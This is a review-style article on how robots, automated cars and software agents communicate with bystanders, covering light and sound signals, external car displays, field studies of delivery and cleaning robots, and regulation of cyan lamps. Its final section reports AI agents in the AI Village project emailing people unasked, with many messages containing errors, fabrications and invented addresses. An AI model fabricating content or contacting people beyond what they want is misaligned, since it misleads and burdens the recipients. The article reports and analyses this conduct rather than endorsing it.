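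Lights need no language, but people don't agree on what they mean. Before their main experiment, Chi and colleagues showed four people at a senior care home animations of their cat, with a flashing blue light as the reminder to take medicine. All four associated blue with a medical emergency. *Human-Robot Communication*, a review of how robots use lights to show their state, found that designers reuse the same combinations of colour, pattern and speed for different states, such as being blocked and having an error, and recommends standardising them. Standard signals would help people who meet several makes of robot, since what they learn from one may now be wrong for the next.

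People with low vision may not see a robot's lights. Some of the people Bhat and Zhao interviewed found the indicators on robot vacuum cleaners too small and dim to see, and colour-blind participants had trouble telling the colours apart. Larger lights with distinct patterns would help both groups, but not people who are blind.

Sound reaches people who aren't looking. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, researchers added a waving flagpole to a street robot to attract passers-by, then tried sound when the flagpole didn't significantly increase engagement. But other noise on the street can mask a robot's sounds. *Sound Matters* (Agrawal, Wessels and colleagues, 2024) measured how close a robot must be for people to hear it moving. Eighteen people with normal hearing listened through headphones to recordings of two robots, mixed with background noise. They reliably detected a four-legged robot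 at 17.8 metres on average, but a small wheeled one only at 3.5 metres. Averaged over both robots, the distance fell from 18.6 metres against noise as loud as a conversation to 2.8 metres against noise as loud as a busy restaurant.

The researchers recorded the wheeled robot at only 0.1 metres per second, so a delivery robot at full speed may be easier to hear, but the participants were listening for it. If a pedestrian and a robot approach each other at walking pace and she first hears it at 3.5 metres, they will meet about a second and a half later. A spoken warning would have to start when the robot is farther away and be loud enough to hear over the traffic.

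## What have displays on self-driving cars shown about signalling to strangers?

Researchers have studied signals to strangers far more on cars than on delivery robots. An external display, which engineers call an external human-machine interface (eHMI), uses lights, screens or sounds on the outside of an automated vehicle to signal to other road users. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) analysed 620 publications on the subject from 2014 to 2025, most from 2018 onwards.

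Pedestrians appear in 424 of these publications, drivers in 73 and cyclists in 51. Most concern passenger cars, and only 28 concern goods vehicles, including trucks, vans and delivery robots. Lights are the most common design (163), followed by screens (153). Few publications cover the situations in which a bystander is most likely to get hurt. Only 14 examine malfunctions, misleading signals or excessive trust, 10 examine vehicles on real roads, and 4 examine distracted people.

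Tran and colleagues compared the conclusions of 55 earlier reviews and taxonomies. They could not pool the results statistically because studies used the same name for different measures and some did not report the size of their effects.

### Describe the car, don't instruct the pedestrian

The reviews agree that pedestrians need some information from an automated car, and that the car's movement does not always provide enough. They favour simple visual cues. They also agree that a display should show what the car is doing ("stopping") instead of telling the pedestrian what to do ("walk").

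This last recommendation, against giving pedestrians instructions, sacrifices some clarity to avoid misleading them about whether it is safe to cross. In some experiments, pedestrians preferred instructions, and people interpreted "WALK" and "DON'T WALK" more easily than vaguer messages. But a car can't guarantee that the rest of the road is safe. A pedestrian who obeys "WALK" may step into the path of a second car in the next lane, and someone further along the kerb may think the message is for her.

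### Does a pedestrian need a display at all?

The reviews disagree about whether a car needs a display as well as readable movement. Critics argue that pedestrians already decide mainly from a car's speed and distance, so they don't need a display to replace the driver. In early trials, researchers made a car look driverless by hiding the driver inside a costume or behind a screen, and pedestrians mostly went on reading its movement as usual. Critics also argue that a display draws attention people need for the traffic, and that different signals from different manufacturers on the same street would confuse everyone.

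Supporters reply that drivers also use eye contact and gestures, and that these matter when movement is ambiguous. A display can show things that movement can't, such as whether a computer is driving.

Much of this dispute depends on how well people can read braking. Lau, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *From Visions to Reality*, review an experiment in which people pressed a button when they noticed a car slowing down. They noticed sooner when the car had been going faster and when it braked early. Movement is therefore least informative when a car is already moving slowly, as in a car park or a street without marked priority. Wilbrink and Oehl (2026), in *Pedestrian interaction with multiple highly automated vehicles*, add that automated cars tend to brake more smoothly and later than human drivers, without the small changes of speed that pedestrians interpret as signals.

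Improving how the cars brake would help, but it has a drawback. In a virtual-reality experiment that Lau and colleagues also describe, people preferred a car that started braking 25 metres away to one that started at 16 metres, but they took longer to recognise that the car braking earlier was giving way. The researchers thought people may have used the extra time to feel sure.

Tran and colleagues propose asking when a display helps, whom it helps and in what form, rather than whether self-driving cars need displays at all. They compare the dispute to the one over pedestrian crossings that beep or vibrate. Even organisations representing blind people in the United States disagreed about whether those signals were necessary, before the debate turned to which crossings should have them. The comparison seems fair, although a beeping crossing stays in one place, so local people can learn it.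 It also points to a gap in the car research, which has mostly tested visual displays.

### Why virtual streets give clearer results

Tran and colleagues report that virtual-reality studies tend to find clear benefits from displays, while trials with physical prototypes give mixed results. One reason is that laboratory and virtual studies often record reaction times and correct answers, whereas trials in real traffic often rely on ratings. Another is that a light looks different in a headset than on a real car in daylight.

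The virtual road is usually very simple too. It often has one pedestrian, one car that brakes the same way every time, and no other traffic. The display is almost the only thing that changes, so it is very likely to have an effect. Participants also risk nothing if they misread it.

But realism can't be the whole explanation. Lau and colleagues describe one study with a real car in which pedestrians started crossing significantly earlier when a light band signalled that the car would yield, and another in which the difference was not significant, though people felt safer. A BMW simulator study also found no difference between displays, except that people crossed earlier after the researchers had explained what the signals meant, so some of the disagreement may come from how much participants knew about the signals.

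Lau and colleagues tested a real van on a closed track in Braunschweig. Foil on the windows hid the driver, and 43 people stood at the roadside wearing ear muffs so that they couldn't hear the electric motor. The van approached at 30 km/h with its cyan light band off, glowing steadily to show that it was driving itself, or pulsing to show that it would yield. When the light pulsed, people started crossing earlier, trusted the van more and felt safer than when it was steady or off.

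So a display can help with a real vehicle on a real road surface, but these participants weren't like bystanders. The researchers had shown them both light patterns and given them three practice runs with the display. They had also told participants to cross as soon as they recognised that the van was yielding, which is more or less an instruction to watch for the signal.

### What three minutes of training adds

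*Directional Light-based External Human-Machine Interface with Onboarding* (Janssen et al., 2026) tested the effect of explaining a car's light signals to pedestrians beforehand. In virtual reality, thirty people stood at a roadside while a car approached with or without a cyan light strip along the bottom of its windscreen. When the car was yielding, a bright section moved along the strip towards the pedestrian's side. Otherwise the whole strip glowed faintly. Half of the participants first watched a video of about three minutes that explained these signals.

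Participants pressed a button when they believed that the car was yielding to them. The display made untrained people 0.48 seconds faster and people trained with a video 1.35 seconds faster. Without the display, the video made no significant difference, so it seems to have taught people what the signal meant rather than just making them bolder.

The display had no significant effect on how safe untrained people felt or on their trust in the first two encounters, but the benefit appeared at the third. Trained people felt safer from the start, by 1.14 points on a seven-point scale. An earlier study cited by Lau and colleagues also found that people understood a light band within three encounters.

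Learning what a display means in three encounters is quick for someone who lives near a robotaxi depot, but a visitor may meet only one such car. The figure of 0.48 seconds is an average over eight encounters, so it doesn't describe a first meeting. The study also had only 15 people in each group. Since the car always braked the same way, some of what participants learned may have been how it braked.

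The car research agrees well with the hallway experiment on turn lights, in which one demonstration made a meaningless signal useful.

### When a display misleads or stays dark

A display helps pedestrians most when it comes on before the car's movement is clear, but at that moment they can't check the signal against the movement. In Lau and colleagues' trials with late braking, the light began pulsing 27.5 metres from the pedestrian's path, but the van didn't start to brake until 20 metres. At 30 km/h, the light therefore signalled yielding for about 0.9 seconds while the van was still at full speed. People trusted this combination less than a pulsing light with early braking. Their wariness was justified, because a van with a faulty display would have looked the same during those 0.9 seconds.

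People who have learned to rely on a display may stop checking whether it is right. Janssen and colleagues cite simulator research in which familiarity with a display led pedestrians to misuse it, because they interpreted it too confidently in ambiguous situations. Training people to use a signal makes it more useful, but could also make it more dangerous when it is wrong.

An accurate display can also mislead. *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* (2024) describes an experiment in which people watched videos of an approaching car and indicated when they would start to cross. The display meant either "I am braking" or "I intend to yield to you". Both worked when the car was going to yield. But cars also brake for other reasons, and participants repeatedly took "I am braking" as a sign that the car would let them cross.

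This complicates the advice to describe the car instead of instructing the pedestrian. "I am braking" follows that advice and is true, but it led people to a false conclusion about what the car would do next. Describing the car's intention seems safer than describing its current state. Participants rated the two displays about equally, so their ratings would not have revealed the problem.

The same experiment examined what people infer when a display stays dark. Both displays drew attention to a car's failure to yield by not lighting up. This helps only if pedestrians know that the car has a display and expect it to light up. Trust fell sharply after a car failed to yield. People soon went back to crossing as before, but their trust took longer to recover.

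Displays may also change how people see cars without them. In the statistical model in Janssen and colleagues' paper, the gap in felt safety between the car with the strip and the car without it grew by about 1.5 points over eight encounters among untrained people. About 0.6 points of this came from people feeling safer with the strip, and the other 0.9 came from people feeling less safe with the car that had no strip, although it braked just as before. At the first encounter, people who had watched the video also rated the car without a strip about 0.7 points lower than untrained people did. These estimates are rough because the groups were small.

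Eisele's doctoral thesis, *Effects of Novel eHMIs on Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions* (2025), based on five experiments, similarly found that exposure to displays changed how pedestrians behaved and how they saw encounters with vehicles, including ordinary cars with human drivers. How much they changed depended on how common the displays were. If most automated cars had them, pedestrians might mistake the lack of a display for a sign that a car would not stop.

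### One message, several readers

Suppose two people are waiting 10 metres apart on the same kerb when a car's light band signals that it is yielding. Because the band is visible from every side, it doesn't show which person the car is stopping for. Wilbrink and Oehl warn that a pedestrian could take a signal meant for someone else as permission to cross.

Janssen and colleagues designed their moving strip to solve this problem, but they tested it with one pedestrian at a time. They note that their study can't show whether two people would correctly identify which of them the car was stopping for.

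Several cars can also signal to one person. Wilbrink and Oehl had 40 people in virtual reality cross a space without marked priority while automated cars approached from both sides. Either both cars yielded, only one did, or neither did. People felt safer and understood the cars better with a pulsing light band than without a display. Both measures improved further with simulated smart glasses that drew the car's path on the road, with a white line where it would stop.

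The line is a good signal because it shows a place, so pedestrians don't have to know what a pulse means. Smart glasses also avoid the problem of overhearing, because only the wearer sees the message. But people who didn't choose to deal with the car are unlikely to have bought glasses for it. The study also had only one pedestrian in each scene, so it tested confusion about which car was yielding but not about whom the car was yielding to.

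Drivers and cyclists also read these displays. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) had 40 people take part in 18 short virtual-reality scenes as pedestrians, drivers and cyclists. In half of the scenes, a cyan band around the automated car blinked when the car was giving way. Other scenes added people standing nearby or someone crossing the participant's path.

People in all three roles felt safer with the display (1.62 versus 0.64 on a scale from −3 to 3). They also trusted the car more (3.72 versus 2.97 out of 5) and found the scenes less mentally demanding. Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can serve everyone.

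The timings are less encouraging. Drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner with the display, and pedestrians showed no significant difference. But cyclists, who had the right of way and were supposed to ride straight on, entered 1.4 seconds later. They may have spent the extra time watching the display, since they looked at the car more in some of the scenes where it had one. Several comments suggest that the signal came too late, after the car's movement had already made its intention clear. Colley and colleagues recommend starting the signal three to five seconds before the car arrives.

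The paper states that the researchers left the signal unexplained to test whether it was intuitive. However, participants read an introductory text, included in the appendix, which said that the strip would blink as soon as the vehicle intended to let them cross. Even after reading it, one participant thought that the blinking might need an explanation. The results therefore show how one explained signal works in three roles, but not how a stranger would interpret it.

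### What is on the road, and what the rules allow

Companies have put only a small part of this research into practice. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in the United States, has a lighted dome on the roof of its cars. According to Tran and colleagues, the dome first displayed identifiers in 2020 so that riders could find their car. By 2023 it also displayed messages for bystanders, including symbols about people crossing or getting in and out, and a warning to cyclists that a door was about to open.

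Navya and Drive.ai tried displays with text, symbols and emoji. In China, Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai rely mainly on how their cars move to signal to pedestrians, and no public source documents widespread use of displays on them. This is some evidence that a driverless service can operate without displays, but it doesn't show how well pedestrians understand the cars.

Potter (2026) reports in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that Mercedes-Benz tested turquoise lamps in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025. The lamps show only that the automated system is driving. Regulators are now writing rules for such lamps.

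| Where | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Proposal, October 2026 | Optional cyan lamps, four to eight per vehicle |
| United Nations vehicle rules | Working draft, September 2026 | Blue-green lamps, with requirements that apply if a vehicle has them |
| Singapore | Rules for trials, 2024 | Authorities can require distinctive lighting in automated mode |
| China | Draft standard, 2023 | Specifications for marker lamps |

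*U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (EconoTimes, 2026) dates the American proposal, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, to 23 October. The lamps would come on only when nobody in the vehicle has to watch the road. They would have to glow steadily and switch on and off together. The proposal covers more than robotaxis. *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) presents it to truckers as a way to tell whether a truck is driverless.

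The United Nations draft has become less demanding. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a June draft by an international group of lighting experts, would have made front and rear lamps mandatory. The September draft listed by GlobalAutoRegs applies only to vehicles that have the lamps, and includes a tentative statement that nothing prevents a ban on using them. Another September document, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), gives social acceptance, traffic enforcement and the passage of emergency vehicles as reasons for steady lamps, but does not include helping pedestrians decide when to cross.

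China's position is less clear. In August, Carscoops' *China Is Banning The Turquoise Self-Driving Lights That Were Never Actually Legal* (2026) reported a ban, while Potter wrote in October that China was studying similar lights. Both could be true if the government is removing lights that carmakers installed without permission while it prepares a standard.

All of these lamps show that a machine is driving, which is the first thing a bystander may need to know. They don't show whether the car has detected her or will stop. In Lau and colleagues' experiment, the steady light carried the same information as the proposed American lamps, and the pulsing light did better. The American draft would ban pulsing marker lamps and extra cyan lights along the body, which would rule out the cyan bands that many researchers have tested.

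Caution is reasonable because a steady lamp doesn't signal that a car will yield, and so can't signal it falsely. A slow pulse like the one in Lau and colleagues' experiment takes about 1.5 seconds, in which a van at 30 km/h covers more than 12 metres. Someone who glances up for a moment might not be able to tell a pulsing light from a steady one. But because the American lamps would be optional, their absence would mean little. A car without them could have a human driver or be a driverless car whose maker had decided against lamps.

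### Pedestrians who take advantage

Clear signals could also make pedestrians less willing to wait. Adam Millard-Ball, who studies transport planning, argued in 2018 that pedestrians will exploit a car they know will always yield. He described crossing a road as a game of chicken, in which pedestrians usually wait because a human driver might be drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop. If an automated car is certain to stop, they can walk out whenever they like, and the car will make slow progress through a busy city.

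The argument depends on how certain the pedestrian is that the car will stop. If she minds being hit a million times as much as she minds waiting, stepping out makes sense only if the chance that the car won't stop is below about one in a million. A general reputation for caution wouldn't justify that much confidence in a particular car, which may not have seen her or may be too close to brake. A display confirming that the car is yielding could give her more confidence, and a cyan lamp would at least show her which cars to try stepping in front of.

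There is some evidence that people take advantage of driverless cars. Tran and colleagues cite field research on "griefing", in which people deliberately harass or obstruct the cars. They also describe a General Motors patent for a vehicle that warns hostile pedestrians, then changes its route or notifies the authorities. These sources show that the problem occurs and that at least one carmaker has planned for it, but not how often pedestrians step out because they expect a car to stop.

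The experiments on displays can't show whether people learn to exploit self-driving cars, because participants usually had no reason to hurry and had instructions about when to cross. With each encounter in Janssen and colleagues' study, people signalled 0.11 seconds earlier that they were ready to cross. They might have been learning to exploit the car, or just getting better at recognising when it was yielding. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to observe whether people who pass driverless cars every day start stepping out before the cars have begun to slow down.

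## What happens when people meet robots in real public places?

Delivery and cleaning robots have worked in some public places long enough for researchers to watch people who meet them by chance. Five field studies describe these meetings in detail.

| Place | Robots | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Milton Keynes and Northampton, England | Starship delivery robots | About 12 hours of video from three days |
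| Two districts of Seoul | Delivery robots from two companies | More than 120 hours of fieldwork, with interviews |
| A large European airport | Two floor-cleaning robots | Six hours of video, with 40 clips chosen for analysis |
| An underground passage in Ulm, Germany | Two floor-cleaning robots | Two hours of video showing 498 pedestrians |
| A university campus in Sydney | A mock delivery robot under remote control | 15.5 hours on site, 29 occasions of helping, 45 interviews |

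None of the people who walked past the robots had been recruited. In England, Seoul and the airport, the robots were doing their normal work. In Ulm, researchers chose the robot and its route, and in Sydney, researchers built the robot and steered it themselves.

Two other studies give less detail about what people did. Abe and Colombino, who filmed the office delivery fleet, attributed the lack of mutual engagement to the robots' limited physical and social presence. Another team studied more than 300 chance encounters outdoors, partly by deliberately breaking everyday expectations to reveal how people made sense of a robot.

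In a laboratory, researchers can change one thing about a robot at a time and ask everyone what they expected it to do. Field researchers can rarely do either, and of the five studies only the one in Ulm coded how each pedestrian moved. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) chose the 40 airport clips in *Walking with Robots* because something went wrong, went very smoothly, or looked typical or unusual, so the clips show what can happen but not how often. They also show luggage, queues and the crowds that appear when a plane lands, which are missing from a laboratory hallway made of room dividers.

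### Who makes room?

A window cleaner on an English street saw a Starship robot coming, stopped work and moved aside. The robot seemed to slow down, where a person would probably have hurried through the gap. The cleaner said "hurry up" and gave it a little kick.

Most of the adjustments that Pelikan and colleagues filmed were harder to spot. A restaurant worker pulled in a trolley and waited for a robot to pass before putting down a traffic cone. Two people walking side by side went into single file and squeezed past a lamp post. Another pedestrian, caught between a robot and a lamp post, turned sideways and lifted a bag out of the way. People did this with so little fuss that the robots seemed almost invisible.

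Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, report that in Seoul, too, pedestrians typically stepped aside, slowed down or changed direction while the delivery robot kept going. If someone stood in its way, it honked like a car or played a recorded voice saying, "Hello, I'm delivering, let me pass." Cheon and Shin call this pattern "robot privilege".

The robots almost always used these sounds on people. One honked repeatedly at someone who was handing out leaflets and looking at a phone, but it silently went round a barking dog. Robots also went round signs, boxes and other robots, so they could give way, at least where there was space, but they were designed to have people do it instead. The spoken message is easy to understand, but it tells the pedestrian what to do, which reviews of car displays advise against.

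In the laboratory hallway, people did about three quarters of the work of avoiding a collision, even when the robot used the best controller. Cheon and Shin rarely saw a robot in Seoul move first to avoid someone, though nobody measured how the work was split there.

People who work on these streets have learned to plan around the robots. A cargo driver knew that two of them came past together at lunchtime and moved his cart beforehand. A building manager recognized test days by the young man walking behind the robot. Passers-by called the robots cute and liked their eyes, but a security guard said the eyes couldn't see sideways and that corners were the problem. These remarks suggest that people learn useful things about a robot by seeing it repeatedly, even when nobody asks them to study it. However, the remarks come from informal interviews, and nobody checked whether the workers' predictions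 were right.

### Does smooth passing mean that people understood the robot?

In Ulm, 91% of the pedestrians looked at the robot and 55% changed direction. Of those who changed direction, 95% were still more than 1.2 metres away when they did. People can avoid a machine they don't understand by giving it plenty of room, so these figures don't necessarily show good coordination. For the larger robot, 64% changed direction, compared with 48% for the smaller one, which would make sense if people were responding to the robot's size rather than to what they expected it to do next.

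The figures are uncertain. When a second person coded part of the video, the two coders agreed only moderately better than chance on who had changed direction (a kappa of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers also left out anyone who turned off into a side exit, so they may have missed people who avoided the robot altogether.

Pedestrians looking at their phones changed direction about as often as everyone else. Only 38 people were in this group, and 27 of them looked at the robot at some point, so the study can't show how people fare if they never notice it.

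The airport videos show people trying to work out what a robot is doing and getting it wrong. A cleaning robot stopped directly in front of a couple and a mother with her child. They stopped too. When the robot hadn't moved for a few seconds, they began to walk round it, but it started moving again, towards the mother and child. The mother had to pull the child along to get past in time.

When a robot stops, the stop is an implicit cue that could mean the robot is giving way, is stuck, or is about to turn. Brown and colleagues call this the "halting problem", a term from earlier research on self-driving cars. Stopping may be the safest action when someone is close, but it helps people only if they know how long the robot will stay there.

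In another clip, a robot headed for the gap between the first and second people in a café queue. They moved apart to let it through. The robot stopped, wiggled and then went round the far end of the queue, where a third person had to get out of its way. The people in the queue had quickly and sensibly inferred where the robot was going, but this didn't help them because the robot changed course.

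A robot can also stop for a reason that nobody on the street can see. In England, a Starship robot braked abruptly on some markings on the ground while a pedestrian was walking behind it. The pedestrian stopped just in time, with one arm out for balance. Pelikan and colleagues saw many sudden stops like this and experienced some themselves.

A company that counted only collisions would record all of these encounters as successes. Brown and colleagues ask whether such robots are good enough. The cleaning staff said the robots saved time, the delays were short, and people in public places are used to working round obstructions. But the researchers argue that small frustrations add up and that the robots depended on cleaners to supervise them and take over when they got stuck. Both views are reasonable while an airport runs only a few robots, but the case for "good enough" weakens as the number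 grows, because people have to make room for them more often.

### A robot that shows its uncertainty

When a robot can't decide whether it is safe to go on, a remote operator may take over without anyone on the street knowing. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* tested an alternative, in which the robot showed passers-by what it was unsure about. The researchers built a white box on wheels, 60 centimetres high and labelled "on delivery", and drove it up to a puddle with leaves in it. A pair of lenses like binoculars then flipped open. Anyone who bent down and looked in saw a picture with the puddle highlighted, a short explanation and a request for help, and could answer aloud.

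People helped the robot 29 times. The researchers' foot traffic estimates suggest that about 13,000 people went past, or roughly 450 for each time someone helped. This ratio is rough because the estimates come from short video samples and the robot was not stuck the whole time. Adding a waving flagpole and then a beep made little difference. At the busiest location, people helped 4 times in 2.5 hours with the flagpole alone and 6 times in 3 hours with both.

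The display worked well for those who looked at it. On 27 of 29 occasions, someone read the message before helping. People typically checked the puddle and then told the robot to keep going, though a few cleared the path or pushed the robot instead. The paper contrasts this with an earlier robot that asked people for directions aloud and got them from only 36 people in about 100 attempts. The comparison is unreliable because the Sydney researchers counted an interaction only when someone engaged with the robot to help it, which leaves out people who looked into the lenses and walked off.

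The researchers also interviewed 21 people who had noticed the robot but walked on. Nine hadn't realised that it needed help. Some people mistook the waving flag for a greeting, or the beep for a warning not to bump into the robot. Another nine understood that it was in trouble but left it alone, mostly because it belonged to someone else or because they thought it needed an expert. The other three were in a hurry. A clearer signal might have helped the first nine, but the second nine needed to know that they were allowed to help, like the people in Tallinn who hesitated to touch a stuck robot.

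Ten of the 24 people interviewed after interacting with the robot said they trusted it more as a result, and one trusted it less. One researcher was listening and choosing the replies on the robot's screen while another drove it forward, but some people thought it would learn from their answers. One group was delighted that it "understands". The display had told them what the robot's problem was supposed to be, but left them with a false picture of how the robot worked. A commercial robot might learn from such answers, but a passer-by would have no way to check.

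Even an honest version of this display might be unfair, because the company would get free work from people who are not its customers. The researchers acknowledge this, and they also worry that a design made to arouse curiosity could become manipulative. The lenses also have a practical drawback, because people have to bend or squat and see well enough to read the message.

### People who can't easily step aside

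As Cheon and Shin point out, a robot often gets through smoothly because the people in its way notice it and move in time. In the busier of the two districts in Seoul, many pedestrians were on their phones and didn't look down, so they often nearly walked into the knee-high robots, though they could usually dodge at the last moment. Someone on crutches might not manage that, and someone with poor balance might have fallen over when the robot in England braked in front of them.

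Blind pedestrians may get no warning until a robot is already in front of them. All the blind people Bhat and Zhao interviewed wanted robots to make a distinctive sound, but the robots in Seoul honked or spoke only when a person blocked their way. A blind pedestrian who heard the honk or message would know that she had to move, but not which side was clear.

Features that make streets more accessible can cause trouble for robots. Tactile paving, the raised pattern that blind people feel with their feet or a cane, repeatedly disrupted the robots in Seoul. In *Making Sense of Public Space for Robot Design*, Pelikan, Mutlu and Reeves note that uneven surfaces can make a robot slow down or brake sharply. If a robot stops on tactile paving, it obstructs the path a blind person is following.

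Several robots together can block a whole pavement. On 31 August 2026, a runner in Chicago filmed a cluster of Coco delivery robots. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), the company apologised and said that an error had made several robots change route at once as they left their station. A wheelchair user might have had to turn back and look for a dropped kerb.

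Young children may not try to avoid a robot. In England, some ran up to Starship robots to inspect them and blocked the robots' way. An adult with a small child has to predict what both the child and the robot will do, and the mother at the airport had only a moment to do it.

There is far less evidence about disabled pedestrians than about people who can easily step aside. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (Cheon and Shin, 2026), a companion paper on the Seoul fieldwork, cites a pilot on American pavements in which researchers found obstructions and accessibility problems. But none of the five studies in the table set out to observe wheelchair users or blind people. Video of a street also can't show the people who avoid that street because of the robots.

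### Testing, touching and kicking

Pelikan, Mutlu and Reeves report that when robots are new, people test them by coming very close, jumping into their path or putting obstacles in front of them. This can be a nuisance, but bystanders can't read a robot's settings, and seeing whether it stops is one of the few ways they can find out what it has detected.

Much of the touching in Seoul seemed casual. People fiddled with the robots' antennas, and some who were waiting for food opened the lids of robots parked outside restaurants. A delivery rider included touching among the many things a delivery robot has to cope with, saying that "everyone touches it at least once". In Sydney, by contrast, some people left the robot alone because it was someone else's property, and one of them said that touching it would be rude. Bystanders evidently don't share a rule about what they may do to a robot, and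 the robots give them little guidance.

Observers can easily misjudge this behaviour. In the full video, the window cleaner stops work to let the robot pass, has to wait because it is slow to do so, and then kicks it. Pelikan and colleagues interpret the kick as an attempt to hurry the robot along, but a clip that began with the kick would look like abuse. The cleaner might not have kicked the robot if it had moved through the gap promptly or shown why it couldn't.

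Some people were less friendly. A pedestrian in England grabbed a robot's antenna and pulled it in passing. Clearer movement would probably not prevent this. It could even encourage some kinds of testing, since a robot that obviously always stops is easy to delay on purpose. None of the field studies compared how often people harassed robots that were easier or harder to understand, so clearer movement could either increase or reduce harassment.

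### Is walking past a form of consent?

People can accommodate a robot without accepting it, so Pelikan and colleagues warn against a company treating thousands of uneventful encounters as a sign that the public accepts its robots. The window cleaner made room for the robot but was still annoyed. Other people step aside because they are in a hurry or want to avoid a collision.

Asking people doesn't settle the matter either, because their answers depend on when they are asked. Cheon and Shin found that office workers in Seoul called the robots a nuisance on their way to lunch, but on the way back some patted them and said, "Oh, it's here again!"

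Researchers face the same difficulty when they film in public. Brown and colleagues had permission from the airport and wore signs saying that they were recording for research. They didn't ask each passer-by for consent, because hundreds of people went past and stopping them would have changed the behaviour under study. Nobody approached them to object, but that doesn't show that people agreed, because those on their way to a plane may have had objections and no time to raise them.

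Notices can still be useful without counting as consent. Self-driving shuttle buses in Sweden carry a written warning that they may brake hard, which helps cyclists behind them keep a safe distance. A notice could also tell people who runs a robot and whether a person is controlling it. Cheon and Shin suggest a display that shows when remote assistance is active. But in Seoul, they found robots beside large "autonomous driving" signs, while the staff who followed the robots wore casual clothes and hid from customers.

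Permits let public authorities set conditions on behalf of people who can't negotiate with a robot company themselves. Whether permits protect bystanders depends on those conditions. In July 2023, a South Korean ministry gave delivery robots a two-year exemption from road traffic rules to help the industry develop. Cheon and Shin propose that such programmes also review the effects on people who already have difficulty using pavements, and require companies to publish how often humans have to intervene. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) reports that some American cities are exploring ways to use data and revenue from the robots to make pavements more accessible. That could benefit wheelchair users, but it would also give a city a financial reason to allow more robots.

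Giving every pedestrian the right to refuse robots would be hard in practice, because one person's objection would stop the service for the whole street. Nobody has such a right against delivery vans. But some people, unlike pedestrians, can already refuse robots at certain times. Shop owners in Seoul, for example, stop accepting robot orders when they get too busy.

Communities can refuse robots on behalf of the people who use their streets. Residents of San Francisco called for a ban on delivery robots soon after companies introduced them. Pelikan, Mutlu and Reeves argue that designers should consider narrower limits, such as keeping robots away from some places or events. They describe self-driving buses that kept blocking the road near a school while parents were dropping off their children. The parents honked, and the operators rescheduled the buses to start after the morning rush.

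## What can outsiders see when a software agent acts for someone else?

A pedestrian who meets a delivery robot can see that it is a machine and which way it is facing. Someone who gets a message from a software agent may not know that a machine sent it, because agents use the same channels as people.

An agent combines a language model with a program that acts on the model's output. A person types in a goal. The model picks an action, such as opening a web page or filling in a box, and the program performs it and returns the result so that the model can pick the next one. This can continue for hours with nobody watching. Some agents send email by opening Gmail in a browser and clicking the buttons, so their messages are sent the same way as a person's.

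| Channel | What the recipient sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Email | A name and address, the text, and any notice the operator added | The agent's instructions, who else got a message, and whether a person read it first |
| Web form | The completed fields | That an agent filled them in, and why |
| Booking | A customer's name, a time and contact details | What the agent may agree to, and whether it has also booked elsewhere |
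| Code contribution | The proposed change, and the account's profile and public history | Who runs the account, and what the agent will do if the answer is no |
| Phone call | A voice and perhaps a number | Whether the voice is synthetic, who asked for the call, and where the answers go |

Outsiders can't see everything behind a person's message either. A receptionist doesn't know which other clinics a patient has phoned, but she can normally assume that somebody chose to contact her and knows what the message says. Neither assumption is safe when an agent writes. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) also point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that the person who gives an agent a task may not be the one who bears the result. A booking agent could cancel another passenger's travel, and that passenger might find out only that the booking was gone.

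### Emails with an AI label

On Christmas Day 2025, an AI agent emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, to thank him for his work. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reprints the message. The email listed the sender as "Claude Opus 4.5", the name of an AI model made by Anthropic. The text below the signature included the name and web address of a project called AI Village, and a notice that Pike was interacting with an AI system whose conversations were public by default.

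Pike therefore knew from the start that he was dealing with an AI, which model it was and which project it belonged to. He posted a furious reply on the social network Bluesky, objecting to the money and resources that go into AI and to being thanked by a machine. Nothing in his reply suggests that he felt deceived. A better label would not have helped, because identifying the agent didn't settle whether he wanted to hear from it.

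The label also left out a lot. Sage, the non-profit that runs AI Village, gives several AI models their own computers and email accounts and sets them goals. The goal that day was "Do random acts of kindness." The agent found Pike's email address through GitHub, a site where programmers share code, where adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change reveals its author's email. In the half hour before it wrote to Pike, the agent had thanked two other programming language designers. After writing to him, it began looking for a fourth person.

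AI Village publishes a replay of what its agents do, so in principle anyone could find this out. But Willison, an experienced programmer, couldn't easily find the email in the replay. He captured the data behind the web page and had an AI coding tool write scripts to search it and put the events in order. Few people who receive a thank-you note would be able and willing to do that.

The label even misled some people. Willison saw comments from people outraged that Anthropic would send such emails, although Anthropic had no part in the experiment. They could tell from the model's name who had made the software, and they assumed the maker was responsible for the message.

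Pike could ignore the email, answer it in a conversation that the project would publish by default, or complain in public. He complained publicly, and the team then instructed its agents not to send unsolicited email, as AI Village co-creator Adam Binksmith told Willison. But Pike is famous, and earlier recipients had not had the same effect. AI Village had reported in November that its Claude agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, most of them containing errors or fabrications. Many of these emails probably reached nobody, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. Binksmith conceded that the team should probably have changed the instructions then.

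*AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published by the security expert Bruce Schneier in September 2026, includes two emails he received from agents that explained themselves more fully. According to the first email, an operator had given the agent a server, $4.75 in digital currency and 24 hours to turn the money into $10. The agent had three rules: it must not use its operator's identity, must not forge documents or get round identity checks, and must not claim to be human to anyone who sincerely asked.

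So unlike Pike, Schneier had the agent's goal, budget and rules. But neither email named an operator. The rule against borrowing the operator's identity is a sensible guard against impersonation, but the agent could have named its operator without pretending to be them. The first email also linked to a ledger of the agent's activities, though the ledger came from the same sender.

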